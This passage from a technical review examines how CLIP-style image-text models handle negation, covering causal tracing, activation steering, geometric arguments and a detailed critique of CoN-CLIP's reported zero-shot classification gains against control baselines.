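The accuracy delta can grow even without any understanding of negation. Sammani and colleagues cite an observation by Alhamoud and colleagues that CoN-CLIP places all negated captions at the same point, whatever they negate. If a thousand negated class prompts had the same embedding, the model would perform at chance on them, with an accuracy of about 0.1%, and its accuracy delta would be close to its maximum.

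The same weights encode every sentence, so fine-tuning the text encoder on negated captions will also move the embeddings of ordinary class prompts. This will change the predicted class of some images, for better or worse. New vocabulary in the captions or a badly chosen learning rate could move "dog" relative to "wolf" just as easily as negation could.

### Where the text encoder processes "no"

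CLIP could fail at negation because its text encoder discards the word "no" early on, or because the encoder keeps the word but it has too little influence on the final score. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt, 2024) studies the encoder with causal tracing, which copies activations from one run of a network into another to see which ones matter.

They used 490 examples from VALSE, a benchmark of image-caption matching. Each example has a photograph, a true caption and a false one that differs only in the negation, such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". The negated caption is the true one in about half the examples. CLIP chose correctly 68.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Quantmeyer and colleagues added "some" to the plain plural sentences so that both captions had the same number of tokens, then proceeded in three steps:

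1. They ran the text encoder on the negated caption and stored its activations at every layer and every position in the sentence.
2. They ran it on the plain caption, but replaced the activation at one position in one layer with the stored one.
3. They measured how far this single replacement moved the caption's score towards that of the negated caption.

If $S$ is the image's score with the plain caption, $S_{\text{neg}}$ its score with the negated caption and $S^*$ its score after the replacement, the causal tracing effect is

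$$\text{effect} = \frac{S - S^*}{S - S_{\text{neg}}}$$

An effect of 1 means that one activation reproduces the full influence of "no", and an effect of 0 means that it contributes nothing.

In the examples that CLIP got clearly right, the effect stays at the position of "no" up to layer 3, then drops sharply there at layer 4 and moves to the last two positions, the full stop and the end marker. In the middle layers, no single position reproduces more than 60% of the influence. From layer 8 onwards, the effect is concentrated at the end marker. When the negated caption is the true one, the noun after "no" also contributes, mostly in the middle layers.

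The method determines where this path starts and ends, because the two captions differ in only one word and the model takes its sentence embedding from the end marker. The real finding is the transfer around layer 4, which the method does not guarantee. The behavior of the attention heads (the components that move information between positions) supports it. Only 8% of them attend noticeably more to "no" than to the word that replaces it, and the most selective one, in layer 4, carries information from "no" to the full stop. A second set of 554 sentences, with no images, showed a similar pattern.

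None of this predicts whether CLIP answers correctly. The selective heads attend to "no" about as strongly in examples CLIP gets wrong, and their attention strength has almost no correlation with the score. The size of the object in the picture is a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.32. When Quantmeyer and colleagues kept only pictures in which the object filled at least a tenth of the frame, accuracy rose to 85%. Some apparent failures of negation may therefore be failures to detect small objects.

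The tracing results come from a small sample. CLIP scored the correct caption clearly higher than the incorrect one in only 153 examples, and in most of the others the two scores were close. Causal tracing divides by the difference between the scores, so it is not very informative when that difference is small. Quantmeyer and colleagues say they cannot explain why the same processing leads to a correct answer only some of the time.

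### A direction for negation

If information about "no" reaches the end marker, it should be detectable there. Sammani and colleagues had a language model write a negated version of each of 4,000 COCO captions, with varied wording, and recorded the activations at the end marker in every layer. They trained a linear classifier on these activations to tell the original captions from the negated ones. At layer 4, it was at least 99% accurate for all three sizes of CLIP they tested. Accuracy was higher in the middle layers than in the first and last ones.

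This shows that the encoder represents whether a sentence contains a negation, but not necessarily what the sentence negates, since a classifier could score 99% by detecting words like "no" and "without".

The weights of the linear classifier form a vector that points from ordinary captions towards negated ones. Sammani and colleagues scaled this vector to length 1 and used it to steer the encoder. For a query with a negation, they changed the activation $h$ at each layer to

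$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\, w$$

where $w$ is the negation direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The factor $\lVert h \rVert$ scales the added vector to the size of the original activation. The best strength was $\alpha$ = 0.13, and much larger values made results worse. Later layers process the shifted activations further, so steering can do more than add the same constant to every negated embedding.

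On SimpleNeg, a set of short queries from Sammani and colleagues, steering raised the share of acceptable top images from 44.9% to 54.3% under the largest judge model. This was slightly better than CLIP-CC12M, which needed millions of synthetic captions but scored one or two points higher than steering under the two smaller judges. Sammani and colleagues also made images for ten unusual queries, such as "a giraffe but not outdoors". Steering raised the number of correct top results from six to eight on this very small set.

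Plain CLIP therefore contains usable information about negation that its scores hardly reflect. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ranked COCO photographs by their similarity to "a X" and to "no X", for many kinds of object. The two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94. For "no X", photographs without the object scored higher than photographs with it only about 12% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

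To find the cause, Alshehri and colleagues split the embedding of "no X" into a part parallel to "a X" and a remainder perpendicular to it. The parallel part dominates the score and gives higher scores to pictures that contain the object. The remainder points in the right direction but is too weak to change the ranking. When they amplified it, the figure rose from 12% to 66%. They also subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for different objects. The resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.62, so their directions are similar but not identical.

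Amplifying the remainder does not always help. For "neither A nor B", the remainder itself gives higher scores to pictures that contain the objects, so the ranking stays reversed. Fine-tuning had not solved the simpler "no X" case either. Five versions of CLIP that other groups had trained on negation or hard negatives got the order right only 9% to 19% of the time.

Alshehri and colleagues then handled negation outside the encoder. They used a language model to find the objects in the query and the words that negate them, and CLIP to estimate the probability $p$ that each object is present. They then adjusted the original score with a formula that uses $1 - p$ for the negated objects. On NegBench's COCO questions, this raised CLIP's accuracy from 39.3% to 60.3% and SigLIP 2's from 27.2% to 65.2%.

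Neither steering nor this adjustment affects a prompt like "a photo of a dog", because Sammani and colleagues steer only queries that contain a negation, and the adjustment is zero for queries without logical words. Accuracy with ordinary class prompts therefore stays the same, even though the methods handle negation better. Both methods are real examples of what the cat and dog example shows in theory, although neither retrains the encoder.

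### Is one shared space enough?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that a space of unit vectors compared by cosine similarity cannot both represent the basic content of images and handle any of attribute binding (which property belongs to which object), spatial relations or negation. This limit would apply to any encoder, however well trained. Ranjbar and colleagues likewise argue that no amount of fine-tuning data would let a single embedding vector represent negation.

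The argument of Kang and colleagues has these main premises:

1. **Content.** An image of a cat must be closer to "cat" than to "dog", and an image of a cat and a dog must be closer to either word than to "horse".
2. **Addition.** The embedding of an image with two objects must therefore be the rescaled sum of the embeddings of the two objects.
3. **Attributes.** Making an object red adds the same "red" vector whatever the object is.
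4. **Opposites.** "Not a cat" must point in exactly the opposite direction to "cat".
5. **Overlap.** "Not a cat" and "not a dog" must be more similar to each other than "cat" and "dog" are, because many images fit both negated phrases.

Premises 2 and 3 together rule out attribute binding. An image of a red car and a black ball has the same embedding as an image of a black car and a red ball, because both are the sum car + red + ball + black. A similar argument for spatial relations uses three images, where the first shares an object's location with the second and a relation between objects with the third. The first image's embedding should therefore be closer to both of the others than to those of unrelated arrangements, but according to Kang and colleagues, moving it closer to the second always moves it further from the third.

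The case against negation uses premises 4 and 5. If "not a cat" is the exact opposite of "cat", and "not a dog" of "dog", then

$$(-t_{\text{cat}}) \cdot (-t_{\text{dog}}) = t_{\text{cat}} \cdot t_{\text{dog}}$$

The two negated phrases are exactly as similar to each other as the two plain ones, which contradicts premise 5.

The content premise is reasonable because classification depends on it, but the addition and opposites premises do not follow from it. Kang and colleagues derive those two premises by looking for the embedding with the best total similarity, but their conditions only require some similarities to be higher than others. Many embeddings satisfy those conditions without having the best total.

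The cat and dog example contains one. With "not a cat" at (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and "not a dog" at (0, −0.6, 0.8), "not a cat" is less similar to "cat" (−0.6) than to "dog" (0). Premise 5 holds because the two negated phrases have a similarity of 0.64, while "cat" and "dog" have a similarity of 0. The detailed proof also requires a picture of a dog to match "not a cat" better than "cat", which is true if every image embedding has a small positive third component. The same construction works for 511 concepts in the 512 dimensions of a small CLIP model.

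*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about attribute binding. It restates the conditions precisely and shows that some placement of the embeddings satisfies them all, so any proof of impossibility needs a further assumption. In 512 dimensions, such placements exist for scenes with up to 256 objects.

A stricter standard for negation would be impossible to meet. It would require "not a cat" to have a similarity near 1 with every picture without a cat, since the phrase is true of all of them. If pictures of 100 different things had mutually perpendicular embeddings, no text vector could have a similarity above 0.1 with every one of them. But classification and search only need to rank similarities in the right order, and Kang and colleagues do not impose the stricter standard.

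The steering result also counts against a geometric explanation of CLIP's present failures. Steering improves the handling of negation while keeping one vector per sentence and the usual cosine similarity, so CLIP does not yet perform as well as such a space allows. Nearly half of the top images still failed the judge's checks, however, so the result does not prove that a perfect space exists.

Kang and colleagues responded to the supposed limit by replacing the single similarity score with a small neural network, which takes as input a grid comparing every token of the text with every patch of the image. Trained on COCO, their method raised accuracy on NegBench's COCO negation questions from 41.5% to 48.6%. But zero-shot classification accuracy fell from 82.6% to 79.2% on Caltech101, a set of everyday object categories, and from 67.7% to 43.7% on Flowers102, a set of flower species. Kang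 and colleagues call the loss minimal compared with the much lower scores of some multimodal language models, but the 24-point drop on Flowers102 is large. The network wasn't trained on any classification prompts, which may explain much of the drop.

### Too few useful examples

A simpler explanation is that CLIP-style models rarely see negation that matters. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, counted captions with negating words such as "no", "not" and "without" in three large public datasets that others have used to train open CLIP models:

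| Dataset | Captions | Share with a negation |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 414 million | 0.70% |
| DataComp-1B | 1.38 billion | 0.75% |
| LAION-2B | 2.08 billion | 0.93% |

Many of these captions do not describe anything missing from the picture. One, for a ribs recipe, reads "You will NOT fail with this technique". People usually caption images with what is there, and the exceptions are often advertisements or headlines.

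At a rate of 0.7%, a batch of 32,768 captions, the size OpenAI used for CLIP, would contain about 230 with a negation. But the same batch rarely includes a matching caption without the negation, so the nouns alone are usually enough to match captions to images.

For attribute binding, Lo calculated how little the training objective rewards a model for doing more than this. The proof uses a simplified contrastive loss with one wrong caption per image. If only 1 in 10,000 wrong captions contains the same words as the true one, ignoring which attribute belongs to which object raises the loss by at most about 0.00007, plus a term that is tiny when unrelated captions are easy to reject. For comparison, guessing between two captions gives a loss of 0.69. The proof does not cover negation, but the reasoning probably applies there too, because pairs of captions that differ only in a "not" must also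 be very rare.

Lo also measured how far apart 18 text encoders place pairs like "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog". For every encoder, the distance was only 25% to 35% of the maximum possible under Lo's theory, given how close both captions lie to a plain list of the same words. NegCLIP, which was trained on captions with swapped words, came closest to that maximum. This fits the view that a lack of contrasting captions in training matters more than a lack of room in the embedding space, though NegCLIP also differs from the other encoders in its training images and in how much of the network was retrained.

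Scarcity of negation in training captions does not seem to fully explain CLIP's difficulty with it, because fine-tuning on captions without added negation can also improve accuracy. While developing their negation-trained model, NegationCLIP, Park and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder twice on the same COCO images, once with the original captions and once with captions to which a language model had added negations. For the ViT-L/14 model, accuracy on the VALSE negation task rose from 66.9% to 74.9% with the original captions and to 79.6% with the negated ones, so the original captions produced almost two thirds of the gain. For the smaller ViT-B/32 model, the original captions lowered accuracy from 71.0% to 68.4%, while the negated captions raised it to 80.2%. The added negations helped at both sizes, but comparing the larger model only with its starting checkpoint would greatly overstate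 their effect.

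## CoN-CLIP: the first reported gain from training on negation

CoN-CLIP is a version of OpenAI's CLIP whose text encoder was further trained on negated captions. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues introduced it in the 2024 preprint *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better*, published in 2025 as *Learning the Power of "No"*. They report that CoN-CLIP rejects negated captions almost without error and, with ordinary prompts, classifies images more accurately than CLIP. But their control experiment shows that most of the classification gain comes from further training on ordinary captions.

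### Negated captions and distractor images

Each training example has four parts: an image, its true caption, a negated caption written by the language model PaLM-2, and a distractor image. The first three come from CC-Neg. Singh and colleagues trained on 188,246 of its examples and kept the other 40,000 for testing.

The distractor image is meant to show roughly what the negated caption describes. For "A woman walks on the beach without her dog", it should show a woman and no dog. Singh and colleagues picked it from COCO with CLIP's own similarity scores. If $s$ is the subject of the caption ("woman") and $o$ the negated object ("dog"), the rule picks the photograph $x$ with the largest value of

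$$\text{similarity}(x, s) - \text{similarity}(x, o)$$

In an example with invented numbers, a photograph of a woman with a surfboard might score 0.25 for "woman" and 0.15 for "dog", a difference of 0.10. A photograph of a woman with a dog might score 0.26 and 0.24, a difference of 0.02, so the rule ranks the surfboard photograph higher.

This calculation leaves out the beach, so the chosen photograph may match only part of the negated caption. Singh and colleagues call the distractors crude reflections of the captions. Park and colleagues consider it a weakness to write the caption before choosing the image, and for their own model they started from an image and wrote a negated caption to fit it.

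### Three loss terms

The training objective is the average of three variations on CLIP's contrastive loss. In a batch of $M$ examples, let $I_i$ be an image, $c_i$ its true caption, $c'_i$ its negated caption and $I'_i$ its distractor image, and let $s(\cdot,\cdot)$ be cosine similarity.

**True image to captions.** For each image, the model must pick the true caption from all the true and negated captions in the batch:

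$$L_1 = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\frac{e^{s(I_i,c_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[e^{s(I_i,c_j)/\tau}+e^{s(I_i,c'_j)/\tau}\right]}$$

**True caption to images.** For each true caption, the model must pick the right image from all the true images and distractors:

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\frac{e^{s(I_i,c_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[e^{s(I_j,c_i)/\tau}+e^{s(I'_j,c_i)/\tau}\right]}$$

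**Distractor image to captions.** For each distractor, the model must pick the negated caption that goes with it:

$$L_3 = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\frac{e^{s(I'_i,c'_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[e^{s(I'_i,c'_j)/\tau}+e^{s(I'_i,c_j)/\tau}\right]}$$

$L_1$ contrasts each image's true caption with a negated one, a comparison that ordinary batches lack. A text encoder that ignores "without" scores the two captions about the same, so the true caption's probability is at most about one half and the loss for that image is at least about 0.69.

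The model can easily reduce $L_1$ by giving a low score to any sentence with a negating word. $L_3$ discourages this, because for a distractor image the negated caption has to score higher than the true one. But $L_3$ doesn't rule out another shortcut. All the true images are web pictures from Conceptual Captions and all the distractors are COCO photographs, so the text encoder could learn to move negated captions towards whatever distinguishes COCO photographs from web pictures, whether or not the named object is missing.

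Singh and colleagues froze the image encoder and trained the whole text encoder, including the layer that turns words into vectors. They trained on a single V100 GPU with a batch size of 256 and a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

### Nearly perfect scores on CC-Neg

With the ViT-B/32 model, CLIP scored the original caption above the negated one in 65.70% of the 40,000 test examples, and CoN-CLIP did so in 99.70%. CoN-CLIP remained accurate on long captions. For captions with "not" that contain five statements about the subject, it scored 99.5%, compared with 56.9% for CLIP.

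CoN-CLIP was less accurate on captions with "no" than on those with more common negation words. Only 437 test captions use "no", while about 65% use "not" and 34% use "without". CoN-CLIP was right on about 93% of the captions with "no", compared with 68% for CLIP. Such captions were presumably just as rare in the training data.

A model could get these scores on CC-Neg by rejecting every caption that contains a negating word. A version trained with $L_1$ alone scored 99.76%, although it never saw a true negated caption in training. Adding the other two losses made no real difference to the score, so the test can't show whether a model has learned when negated captions are true.

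Other groups have found that CoN-CLIP's skill with negation is narrow. *Omni-NegCLIP* reports that the model does well on only one of two kinds of negation task, and *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that it scored 25.7% on multiple-choice negation questions about COCO photographs.

### The accuracy delta

CC-Neg captions negate a detail of the scene. Singh and colleagues tested whether CoN-CLIP could also handle negation of the main subject by classifying images with two sets of prompts, "this is a photo of a {class}" and "this is not a photo of a {class}". Across eight datasets, the accuracy delta, $\Delta = A_{\text{ordinary}} - A_{\text{negated}}$, averaged 0.98 points for CLIP and 62.03 for CoN-CLIP. CLIP therefore picks the class in the image almost as often with negated prompts as with ordinary ones, while CoN-CLIP usually doesn't pick it when the prompts are negated.

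A large Δ does not mean that a model is a good classifier. The first two rows of this table are invented. The last two combine the reported deltas with the models' average accuracy on the same datasets, on the assumption that the ordinary prompts were the same in both tests:

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Negated prompts | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model A | 90% | 89% | 1 |
| Invented model B | 60% | 5% | 55 |
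| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 71.1% | about 70% | 0.98 |
| CoN-CLIP ViT-B/32 | 74.0% | about 12% | 62.03 |

Model A is better for sorting photographs, although its Δ is far lower, because model B makes four times as many mistakes with ordinary prompts. CoN-CLIP's Δ is 61 points higher than CLIP's. Less than 3 of those points come from better accuracy with ordinary prompts, and the rest come from lower accuracy with negated ones.

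Δ is also a poor measure of how well a model handles negation. A model that interpreted the negated prompts correctly would score 0% with them, and picking classes at random would give about 2% on average over these eight datasets. CoN-CLIP's 12% is well above that, so on at least some of the datasets it still tends to pick the class that the prompt negates, though much less strongly than CLIP does. Training seems to have weakened the link between "not a photo of a dog" and pictures of dogs without fully reversing it.

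Small differences in Δ are even less informative. NegCLIP, which was trained on hard negatives, has a Δ of −1.01, and LaCLIP, which was pretrained with reworded captions, has −0.99, so both classify slightly better with the negated prompts. But to a model that ignores "not", the negated sentence is just another template, and accuracy often varies by a point or more between templates, so these values don't show that either model understands negation less well than CLIP.

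### Zero-shot accuracy on eight datasets

Singh and colleagues compared CoN-CLIP with its starting checkpoint at three model sizes. Besides ImageNet, Caltech101 and Flowers102, the tests cover dishes (Food-101), car models (Stanford Cars), cat and dog breeds (Oxford Pets) and two sets of very small pictures of common things, with 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Each cell shows top-1 accuracy in percent for CLIP, then for CoN-CLIP:

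| Dataset | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.36 → 63.36 | 68.35 → 68.95 | 75.51 → 75.93 |
| Stanford Cars | 58.33 → 58.84 | 61.68 → 62.08 | 74.64 → 76.17 |
| Food-101 | 81.15 → 83.39 | 86.89 → 88.13 | 92.10 → 93.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.97 → 90.45 | 88.23 → 90.88 | 91.40 → 95.05 |
| Oxford Pets | 80.08 → 81.66 | 81.82 → 85.45 | 88.06 → 89.32 |
| Flowers102 | 60.50 → 64.74 | 64.14 → 66.69 | 72.42 → 75.12 |
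| Caltech101 | 81.50 → 86.91 | 82.56 → 87.62 | 81.80 → 87.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.18 → 62.31 | 53.54 → 64.49 | 65.95 → 75.39 |
| **Mean gain** | **2.82** | **3.39** | **3.25** |

CoN-CLIP outperforms CLIP in 23 of these 24 comparisons and matches it in the other. None of the prompts are negated, so this is a gain in classification itself.

The preprint and the abstract of the published version both give the average gain as 3.85 points, which the preprint attributes to ViT-B/16. But the preprint's table gives 3.39 for that model, and the table in the supplement to *Learning the Power of "No"* has the same figures. The exact value is 3.385, so 3.85 may be a typo that left out the second 3.

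The gain is also uneven across the eight datasets. CIFAR-100 and Caltech101 account for more than half of it at every model size. On ImageNet, which has the most classes and test images, the three models gained 0, 0.6 and 0.4 points.

### Larger gains where the baseline was low

A weak set of prompts can leave room for a gain that better prompts would also deliver. One way to check is to compare the CLIP baselines in this study with the accuracies that OpenAI published for the same checkpoints, using templates chosen for each dataset. For ViT-B/16:

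| Dataset | CLIP, published by OpenAI | CLIP, baseline in this study | Baseline below published by | Gain of CoN-CLIP over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.6% | 68.4% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Food-101 | 89.2% | 86.9% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 88.2% | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Stanford Cars | 65.6% | 61.7% | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Flowers102 | 70.4% | 64.1% | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Caltech101 | 89.3% | 82.6% | 6.7 | 5.1 |
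| Oxford Pets | 88.9% | 81.8% | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.7% | 53.5% | 15.2 | 11.0 |

The gains are largest where the baseline was furthest below OpenAI's figure. The correlation between the last two columns is 0.95, or 0.79 without CIFAR-100. Some correlation would arise anyway, because both columns subtract the same baseline. Even with these gains, CoN-CLIP stays below OpenAI's figure for plain CLIP on seven of the eight datasets. On CIFAR-100, the dataset with the largest gain, it reaches 64.5%, four points less than plain CLIP scored with OpenAI's prompts.

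The comparison is not exact for Flowers102, Caltech101 and Oxford Pets, because OpenAI averaged per-class accuracy on those three, which can differ from top-1 accuracy over all images. This may explain much of the gap on Caltech101. The measure is the same on the other five datasets.

Cherti and colleagues measured the same OpenAI checkpoints again on two of the datasets, with averaged templates:

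| Dataset and model | CLIP, Cherti and colleagues | CLIP, baseline in this study | CoN-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 63.35% | 63.36% | 63.36% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 68.33% | 68.35% | 68.95% |
| ImageNet, ViT-L/14 | 75.54% | 75.51% | 75.93% |
| Stanford Cars, ViT-B/32 | 59.73% | 58.33% | 58.84% |
| Stanford Cars, ViT-B/16 | 64.61% | 61.68% | 62.08% |
| Stanford Cars, ViT-L/14 | 77.75% | 74.64% | 76.17% |

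Singh and colleagues' ImageNet baselines almost exactly match those of Cherti and colleagues, which suggests that they also averaged templates on ImageNet. CoN-CLIP gains very little on that dataset. On Stanford Cars, Singh and colleagues' baselines are one to three points lower than Cherti and colleagues', and CoN-CLIP still scores below the higher baselines at every model size.

Using a single plain template on the other datasets would explain this pattern, but perhaps not all of the shortfall on CIFAR-100. Fifteen points is a large drop for a template to cause, and the ViT-B/16 baseline on that dataset is lower than that of the weaker ViT-B/32, while OpenAI reports the opposite order. Different class names or a different way of enlarging the tiny pictures could also have lowered accuracy there. The large gains come from tests in which CLIP started well below the accuracy it is known to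 reach.

### Most of the gain comes without negation

A weak baseline leaves room for improvement but does not explain what produced the gain. Singh and colleagues attribute it to negation. They argue that by learning what negating words do, the model stops treating a caption as a loose collection of words and gets better at understanding text in general. In the supplement to the published version, they test this against a baseline ViT-B/32 model fine-tuned on only the true image-caption pairs.

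The next table sets that baseline beside the variants of CoN-CLIP that the preprint tested. "CREPE" is an older set of captions with negations, which are often ungrammatical, such as "Street not has on side a tree":

| Training of ViT-B/32 | Negated captions | CC-Neg accuracy | Mean accuracy, eight datasets | Change from CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP) | – | 65.70% | 71.13% | – |
| True pairs only | no | 61.47% | 73.54% | +2.41 |
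| $L_2$ | no | 56.07% | 72.97% | +1.84 |
| $L_1$ | yes | 99.76% | 73.32% | +2.19 |
| $L_1 + L_2$ | yes | 99.72% | 73.37% | +2.24 |
| $L_1 + L_2 + L_3$ (CoN-CLIP) | yes | 99.70% | 73.95% | +2.82 |
| $L_1$ on CREPE | yes | 69.79% | 70.55% | −0.58 |

Training on true pairs alone gives 85% of CoN-CLIP's gain in classification, but it leaves the model worse than CLIP at rejecting negated captions, as measured by accuracy on CC-Neg. On CIFAR-100, where the gain was largest for this model, true pairs alone raised accuracy from 55.18% to 61.45%, and CoN-CLIP reached 62.31%.

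The $L_2$ result supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. $L_2$ uses no negated captions and lowers CC-Neg accuracy to 56.07%, yet it yields about two thirds of the full gain in classification. But unlike the true pairs used to train the baseline, the distractor images carry some information about negation, since the rule selects them for lacking the negated object.

The result for $L_1$ is the strongest evidence against the paper's explanation. This variant learned to reject negated captions as well as CoN-CLIP did, but its average classification accuracy was 0.2 points below that of the baseline trained on true pairs. Adding $L_2$ did not close the gap. If learning to reject negated captions improved classification, both variants should have beaten that baseline.

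Training on CREPE's captions with $L_1$ gave the opposite combination, raising CC-Neg accuracy by 4 points and lowering classification accuracy by 0.6. This is weak evidence that negation training does harm, because the awkward captions could have caused the drop. But the $L_1$ run on CC-Neg used the same loss, and the average accuracy of the two models differs by 2.8 points, as much as CoN-CLIP's whole gain over CLIP. The choice of images and captions therefore seems to matter more for classification than the presence of negation in the loss.

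On SugarCrepe, average accuracy across the seven types of false caption is 72.7% for CLIP, 75.7% for the baseline trained on true pairs and 76.3% for CoN-CLIP, so the baseline again achieves about 84% of the gain. The preprint highlights CoN-CLIP's large improvements on captions with an added object or attribute, and explains them by its training on negated captions. The baseline, which was trained without negated captions, improved slightly more than CoN-CLIP on both types, from 76.9% to 85.9% for added objects and from 68.4% to 79.9% for added attributes.

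### The remaining 0.4 points

CoN-CLIP still beats the baseline trained on true pairs by 0.41 points on average. It scores higher on five datasets, with the largest gap on CIFAR-10 (1.2 points), and lower on ImageNet, Food-101 and Stanford Cars, by less than 0.4 points each.

A difference this small could come from chance variation between training runs. Singh and colleagues report no repeated runs, but two tables in their supplement give different SugarCrepe scores for the ViT-B/32 CoN-CLIP (87.9% and 85.2% for added objects), so the tables probably describe different runs or different stages of training. Cherti and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 model from scratch twice with identical settings and got ImageNet accuracies of 63.28% and 63.67%. Results should vary less when fine-tuning starts from a shared checkpoint, and an average over eight datasets is steadier than a single test, so the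 advantage may still be real.

If the gain is real, it appears to come from $L_3$, because the variants without that term do no better than the baseline. $L_3$ teaches the model when a negated caption is true, so this would support Singh and colleagues' explanation. But $L_3$ also gives the model a second set of matching images and texts, drawn from COCO, which the baseline never saw. More varied training pairs could help classification whether or not the texts contain a negation. Separating the two explanations would require training the baseline on the same COCO photographs with ordinary captions, and Singh and colleagues did not run that experiment.

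## Later negation-trained models and their zero-shot accuracy

Most later models handle negation better than CoN-CLIP, but there is little evidence that they classify images better than plain CLIP. Only two of the six later papers report ordinary zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. One is by Park and colleagues, who trained NegationCLIP. The other, *Not Just What's There*, introduces CLIPGlasses, an add-on for a frozen CLIP. Both papers also retested CoN-CLIP, with opposite results.

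The table lists their results with those of Singh and colleagues, who made CoN-CLIP. CLIP-bnl is an older model trained to handle negation in video search. The last column shows the change from CLIP on the VALSE negation task, when the same paper measured it.

| Model | Tested by | CLIP version | ImageNet, CLIP | ImageNet, new model | Change | Change on VALSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoN-CLIP | Singh and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 63.36% | 63.36% | 0.0 | – |
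| CoN-CLIP | Singh and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 68.35% | 68.95% | +0.6 | – |
| CoN-CLIP | Singh and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 75.51% | 75.93% | +0.4 | – |
| CoN-CLIP | Park and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 62.02% | 63.08% | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| CoN-CLIP | Park and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 66.71% | 68.57% | +1.9 | −6.9 |
| CoN-CLIP | Park and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 73.44% | 75.38% | +1.9 | −1.1 |
| CoN-CLIP | *Not Just What's There* | not stated | 53.87% | 50.98% | −2.9 | – |
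| NegationCLIP | Park and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 62.02% | 60.97% | −1.1 | +9.2 |
| NegationCLIP | Park and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 66.71% | 66.33% | −0.4 | +11.0 |
| NegationCLIP | Park and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 73.44% | 73.91% | +0.5 | +12.7 |
| NegationCLIP | Park and colleagues | ViT-L/14, larger images | 74.92% | 75.15% | +0.2 | +14.0 |
| CLIP-bnl | Park and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 62.02% | 53.33% | −8.7 | +5.8 |
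| CLIPGlasses, trained on CC-Neg | *Not Just What's There* | not stated | 53.87% | 53.28% | −0.6 | – |
| CLIPGlasses, trained on COCO captions | *Not Just What's There* | not stated | 53.87% | 53.51% | −0.4 | – |

Changes of about half a point are too small to count, because repeated training runs or different prompt templates can easily differ by as much. The results large enough to count are NegationCLIP's loss on the smallest model, CLIP-bnl's much larger loss, and the two opposite findings about CoN-CLIP. Accuracies from different papers are not directly comparable, because plain CLIP's scores range from 54% to 63% at what may be the same model size.

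### NegationCLIP: much better at negation, no better at ImageNet

Park and colleagues built their training captions so that each negation is true of its picture. For each captioned COCO photograph, the language model Llama 3 used the caption to name an object that such a scene could plausibly contain. LLaVA, a multimodal language model, checked that the object was missing from the photograph, and Llama 3 then added its absence to the caption. This produced 147,000 image-text pairs. Another 82,000 came from questions about images where the answer was "no", and these added negated actions and attributes.

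The ViT-B/32 model gained 9.2 points on VALSE when the missing objects in the first set of captions were plausible, compared with 2.8 when they were chosen at random.

Training changed only the text encoder and used CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss. The model gained 9 to 14 points on VALSE, depending on its size. It also gained about 6 points on NegRefCOCOg, a test in which the model matches a description containing a negation to one of two objects of the same kind in a photograph. ImageNet accuracy fell by a point on the smallest model and barely changed on the others.

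In the same tests, by contrast, CoN-CLIP beats CLIP on ImageNet at all three sizes. It is no better than CLIP on VALSE, apart from a negligible gain at the smallest size, and scores 2 to 3 points lower on NegRefCOCOg. If handling negation better improved classification, NegationCLIP should have gained more on ImageNet than CoN-CLIP did. CLIP-bnl also gained on both negation tests but lost almost 9 points on ImageNet.

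CoN-CLIP is much better than NegationCLIP at rejecting false negated captions. On CC-Neg, CoN-CLIP is nearly perfect, while *Omni-NegCLIP* reports 66.2% for NegationCLIP, barely above plain CLIP. But Singh and colleagues' control, trained without any negated captions, did slightly better on ImageNet than CoN-CLIP, which suggests that learning to reject such captions isn't what helps with ImageNet.

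The training pictures are a more likely explanation. CoN-CLIP learned mainly from varied web pictures, and NegationCLIP from COCO's everyday scenes. Fine-tuning on COCO also seems to have lowered ImageNet accuracy in work by Mager and colleagues that did not involve negation. Fine-tuning on the same COCO pictures with their original captions, then testing on ImageNet, would show how much of NegationCLIP's small loss comes from the pictures.

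### Is CoN-CLIP better or worse than CLIP?

*Not Just What's There* reports that CoN-CLIP scores 2.9 points below CLIP on ImageNet and 2.1 points below it on Caltech101 (88.91% against 90.96%). Singh and colleagues had found that, with ViT-B/32, CoN-CLIP matched CLIP on ImageNet and beat it by 5.4 points on Caltech101. ImageNet has 50,000 test images, far too many for a three-point gap to be due to chance. The two set-ups must differ, but *Not Just What's There* does not specify which CLIP version, prompts or CoN-CLIP weights it used.

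The main reason for doubt is plain CLIP's score of 53.87%, which is 9.5 points below the usual result for ViT-B/32, the weakest of the three versions that Singh and colleagues trained. Poor prompts could explain part of the gap. Bare class names might lower ViT-B/32's accuracy to between 58% and 59%, judging by the gain that Radford and colleagues got from averaged templates. ImageNet's original class names might lower it by another 2.4 points, as they did for SigLIP 2, but CLIP would still score about 56%.

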